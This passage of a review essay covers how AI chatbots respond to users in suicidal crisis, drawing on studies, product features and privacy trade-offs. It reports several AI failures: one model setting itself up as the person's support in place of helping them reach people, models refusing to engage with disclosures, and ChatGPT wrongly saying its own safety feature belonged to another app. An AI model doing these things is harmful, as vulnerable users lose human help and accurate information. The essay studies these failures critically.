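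About a third (32%) had no professional or friend available at the time, 33% feared people would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden. One wanted to speak to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". Another's only support was her boyfriend, whom she was having problems with. Most vented or asked for advice.

Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the AI had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the AI kept recommending one. One person found the repeated referrals frustrating and went to sleep.

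Ajmani and colleagues therefore propose that an AI prepare people for human contact instead of only referring them. In a "bridge conversation", it would help the person choose someone to approach, rehearse what to say and plan when to say it. The brother might decide to ring an old friend in the morning and practise his first sentence. The experts made similarly modest suggestions, such as asking whether he has a person or place he can go to tomorrow.

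The proposal makes sense, but the testimonies don't show that it would work. The study had no comparison group, so the people who sought care might have done so anyway. The researchers recruited through Mental Health America, a charity, and required participants to have used AI in a crisis, which probably favoured people who had found it useful. People whose crises ended worst could not take part. Only four of the 53 said active suicidal thoughts had led them to the AI, so it is less surprising that nobody rang a crisis line. The researchers also say a bridge conversation may be wrong when someone needs immediate help.

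### Referring someone and continuing to talk

An AI that mentions a helpline and then stops engaging may leave a person more alone than before, but one that keeps talking all night may become a reason not to call anyone. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how 17 chatbots handle this problem. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down up to ten offers of outside help.

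Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after being refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five product lines where the researchers compared two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

When a person refuses a referral, an AI should neither take the place of human help nor simply repeat the referral. Claude Opus 5, an earlier version of Opus 5.5, answered one refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It had begun to act as the person's support instead of helping them find some, though it still asked about their safety, as the Claude models did in nearly every reply at this stage. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about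 their safety in only 0.7% of replies. Across all replies that urged people to seek help, the models asked what was stopping them only 2.0% of the time.

Asking why someone refuses human help is the obvious thing to try. Someone who won't phone because a flatmate might hear can text instead, and someone who fears the police can ask a helpline when it would call the police. Programmes that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal already include this kind of persuasion. But Nepal and colleagues used the same refusals in every conversation and measured only what the chatbots wrote, so nobody knows yet which response gets more people to a human. They also tested the models without the instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add.

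*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) found that risky replies to suicidal disclosures came mainly from models that overlooked the disclosure, and also from models that refused to engage. A response protocol written by clinicians reduced both problems. Suppressing the refusals made models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. Long conversations need their own tests. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in 86% of the longer scenarios, which also varied more in severity.

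*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from an AI. Most were already in clinical care, so they had not turned to AI for lack of it. Their most common reason was that they didn't want to burden others, and the more severe their condition, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. An AI that follows users' wishes would therefore escalate least often for the people at greatest risk, but overriding those wishes could lead the same people to stop telling it anything.

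### What Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT do now

Most current features leave users to contact human help themselves. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a detector, separate from the model, that displays a banner with local helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan, which is a short list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. Koko, the service behind the disputed GPT-3 experiment, provides the tool. The user can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. Anthropic deliberately shows it for some fiction about suicide and to people who are worried about someone else, which is reasonable because a false alarm does little harm.

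*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Google's Gemini that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line at one touch and remains available for the rest of the conversation. This seems better than a banner that disappears, because someone who refuses help at first may change their mind later.

ChatGPT can also notify someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an adult can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them first. Trained staff then review the situation and aim to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking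 them to check in with the user.

This feature covers more of the five steps than a banner does, but few people may be using it. In September 2026, NPR reported that OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" without giving numbers. A colleague of the reporter opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature, which is in the settings and does not work in voice conversations. When she asked the chatbot about the feature, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. A feature that people must set up before they need it should be part of signing up.

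None of these companies describes a check that a human has reached the user. The Trusted Contact message could include a button for the contact to press after speaking with the user, and OpenAI could try another route if nobody presses it. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI was exploring ways to connect users with licensed professionals through ChatGPT, which would be a more direct handover.

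### Privacy and contacting someone else

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Alerting someone might have saved her, but she might not have told the chatbot anything if she had expected it to do so. One case can't show how often an alert would save a life or how often the fear of one would keep people silent.

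Choosing a contact in advance partly resolves this conflict, because the person consents while thinking clearly. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her organisation's focus groups wanted this option. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to nominate anyone. The contact can also be the source of the distress. The woman whose boyfriend was her only support might well have nominated him, and a message to him after a fight could make things worse for her.

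Contacting someone the user has not chosen is much harder to justify. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and had not told their family, so an alert with any detail could have revealed this to people they feared. Suicide-related acts are also crimes in some countries. With about 12% of alerts correct, an automatic system would expose seven or eight people by mistake for each person it correctly flagged. A human should therefore review the conversation first, and act without consent only if the danger is immediate.

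The same concern applies to what the AI passes on. Anthropic sends nothing to helplines, which protects privacy, but the brother then has to explain his situation again to a stranger. The AI could instead send a three-line summary once he approves it, provided the summary keeps the most urgent detail. Ajmani and colleagues recommend that companies collect as little crisis data as possible, never train models on it and let users delete it.

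### When no human is available

Even when a handover works perfectly, there may be no one available to help. Suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., according to research that Ajmani and colleagues cite. At that time, therapists' offices are closed and a trusted contact is probably asleep. OpenAI's one-hour target, though quick for a company, is a very long wait for someone in immediate danger.

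Anthropic advises people waiting for a helpline to stay on the line, try another channel or service, or fill in the safety plan meanwhile. An AI can help with all of these, but it must be honest about the situation and not write "someone will be with you shortly" unless it has information that this is true. It should keep talking with the person while nobody else is available, even if its protocol is to refer them. It should also urge them to ring emergency services if the danger is immediate, and offer the next service if the first doesn't answer.

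Better software can't fix a shortage of people to answer helplines. Every referral adds to their work, which Google has recognised by promising $30 million over three years to crisis lines around the world. A developer whose product sends thousands of extra callers to a helpline should at least find out whether the helpline can answer them.

### Routing by preference

A helpline could also decide at the start who talks to a human. Pham and colleagues, who studied the Indian copilot, suggest that clients willing to talk to an AI do so, with a human ready to step in, and that those who prefer or need a person go to a counsellor. Counsellors would then have fewer chats, so their tools could help them stay engaged and keep their skills rather than save time. The researchers have not tested this and call its feasibility an open question.

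The idea suits people who fear judgement and would rather tell a machine first. It would also let each client know from the start whether a person was writing, which is unclear with a copilot.

But when clients choose between an AI now and a counsellor in forty minutes, their choice mostly reflects how long they can wait. The helpline would need to show the expected wait and let clients switch at any time without losing their place in the queue. It would also have to keep enough counsellors free for escalations, which is difficult if it introduced the AI to save money.

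The greater danger is that the AI path could attract some of the clients who most need a human, if people with more severe problems are less keen on escalation, as in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. Risk alerts would be correct more often than in a general assistant because more clients are at risk, but a detector with 90% sensitivity would still miss one in ten of those clients. A helpline could begin with clients whose first messages suggest low risk, have counsellors read a sample of the AI's chats each day, and compare how many clients in each group leave early, ask to switch or later need emergency help.
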